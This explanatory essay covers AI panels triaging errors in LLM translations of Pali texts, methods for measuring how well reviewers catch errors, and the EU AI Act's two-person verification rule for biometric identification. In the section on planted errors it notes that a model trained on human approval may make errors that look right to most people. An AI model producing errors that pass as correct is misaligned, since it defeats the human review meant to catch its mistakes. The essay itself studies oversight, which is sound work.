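An AI reviewer could do the sorting. Metzger (2026) tested this in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, using translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Few people can check such translations. Three AI models each translated 15,493 passages into English.

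To find errors, Metzger sampled 3,000 translations, deliberately including many risky ones. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) compared each with the original and an existing human translation. By majority vote, the panel labelled 207 as containing a major error, such as a reversed meaning or a missing essential phrase. After adjusting for the way Metzger chose the sample, this implies major errors in about 2.9% of all the translations.

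The same three models then scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the human version, as they would have to for a newly translated text. Metzger ranked the translations by average score and calculated how many major errors a person would catch by reading only the worst-scoring ones. A weaker panel, made up mostly of the models that had done the translating, scored the translations in the same way, though no model scored its own work. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also judged 500 of the translations and found major errors in 91.

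| Share of translations read | Major errors caught, strong panel's scores | Caught, weaker panel's scores | Caught, strong panel's scores, judged by Metzger | Most that anyone could catch in Metzger's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.4% | 43.5% | 24.2% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 81.6% | 61.4% | 47.3% | 54.9% |
| 20% | 94.7% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 100% |

Most of the fall from 81.6% to 47.3% comes from the limit on how many translations the reviewer read, though Metzger attributes it to the switch from AI judges to a human one. Someone who reads 10% of 500 translations reads 50, and so can catch at most 50 of the 91 with major errors, or 55%. The ranking did very well, since 43 of the 50 translations read had major errors.

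A fairer comparison uses the chance that a randomly chosen translation with a major error ranks as riskier than one without. That chance was 97.0% using the AI panel's labels and 92.4% using Metzger's. Some of the difference may be because Metzger had also filled the 500 with awkward cases, including many on which the AI judgements conflicted.

A team should still not expect to see 81.6%. The three models that ranked the translations were also used to determine which were wrong, so the figures may leave out errors that all three tend to miss. About two thirds of the sample's major errors came from the 500 translations that a preliminary ranking had put at the top, but by Metzger's estimates those 500 contain only about a tenth of the major errors in the whole collection. The remaining errors may be harder to detect. But major errors are also rarer in the whole collection, so reading 10% of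 it could catch a larger share of them.

Translations of passages with rare words and few stock phrases had errors more often. Reading the fifth of translations whose originals were most unusual in this way would catch an estimated 48.7% of major errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. An organisation could calculate this simple indicator before any translation exists. But adding it to the strong panel's scores made the ranking worse.

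The weaker panel added almost nothing to the stronger one, which caught 122 of the 127 major errors the weaker panel would have caught in the top 10%. Metzger acknowledges that this is awkward for anyone who uses the best available model to do the work, because no stronger model is left to sort that work.

An expert who read the 10% of translations that the strong panel rated worst would find a major error in 56% of them, which is an excellent use of scarce expert time. The other 2,700 translations had one major error for every 71. Reading those at random is a poor way to find errors, but an organisation that never does it won't learn what its AI reviewers overlook.

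### Measuring whether the review works

The allocation example needed detection probabilities, which an organisation has to measure for itself. The most direct way is to plant known errors in ordinary work, have reviewers examine it without telling them which items are affected, and count how many errors they find. The organisation then removes any planted errors they missed before release.

Tests with few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection probability could be from about 39% to 78%. If they find 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%.

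A larger problem is that the planted errors may differ from real ones. People tend to invent errors they would notice themselves, whereas a model trained on human approval may make errors that look right to most people. Real AI errors that an earlier review missed are better material, though they still exclude any that nobody has noticed. Planted errors also have to be rare, so that reviewers are no more alert than in ordinary work.

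Overlap between independent reviewers takes less work to measure, because it needs only a record of what each person found before they compared notes. The simplest use of this record is to count the real defects that only the second reviewer found. If plan A's second generalist adds 12.1 defects in 60 hours, each took about five hours to find, and the manager can judge whether that was worthwhile.

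Capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' findings, would again give too low a figure. Under plan A, it would estimate 50 defects when there were really 60, so the organisation would believe that eight or nine had escaped when the true number was 18.5. With a generalist and a specialist on every change, the estimate would be 55. So it is worth having a specialist read at least a sample of changes, even if the routine second reviewer is a generalist.

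Of these measures, only later failures involve real errors with real consequences. For each defect that surfaces after release, the organisation can look up who reviewed the change and whether anyone raised the problem. But this information is late and incomplete. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for two years. Counting failures also makes careful reviewers look bad if they get the riskiest changes. Assigning a second reviewer to some changes at random would remove this bias, although an organisation with few failures might have to wait years for a clear result.

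The measures are most useful together. For example, if a kind of defect keeps turning up after release, the organisation can plant more defects of that kind and see which reviewers notice them.

### A law that requires two people

European Union law will soon set a minimum number of reviewers for one use of AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee any *high-risk* AI system, a legal category that covers certain uses in areas such as hiring and medicine. It doesn't specify how many people for most of these systems, but paragraph 5 bars anyone using a remote biometric identification system from acting on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

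The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as faces with a reference database. The legal text reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, comparing stadium camera footage with a database after an incident falls within the rule, but checking faces at the entrance for people on a banned list doesn't, because visitors actively step in front of the system to get in.

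The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. That could exempt many of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm. Four of the Commission's seven examples of covered systems involve identifying suspects or offenders.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the rule will first apply on 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

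*Recital 73* justifies the requirement by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but cites no evidence that two people catch more wrong matches than one. The decision rule does at least suit the aim of catching them. Both people must confirm a match, so a doubt from either is enough to stop the action. This is the any-reviewer rule applied to wrong matches, and it also means that more correct matches will be rejected.

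How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose a face-search system produces 20 wrong matches and each reviewer catches 70% of them. One reviewer misses six, and two miss an average of 1.8 if their misses are independent. But because the system searches for similar faces, its wrong matches will tend to fool people too. If each reviewer catches 45% of the harder half and 95% of the easier half, two reviewers miss about three. If the second reviewer simply endorses the first one's verdict, they still miss six.

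Pairs did far better than single reviewers at screening medical abstracts, where two people read each abstract. In Chromium OS, where reviewers could see each other's comments and some may not have read the code, extra reviewers made almost no visible difference. The most valuable part of the rule is therefore its requirement that the two people verify separately. The recital interprets this requirement loosely, allowing the system's own operator to be one of the two and suggesting that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

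A log can show that two people pressed a button, but not that either of them compared the faces. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector who relied on the logs would be using a checklist. To find out whether the second person is catching anything, the inspector could plant known wrong matches among the real ones and count how many pairs of reviewers confirm them.
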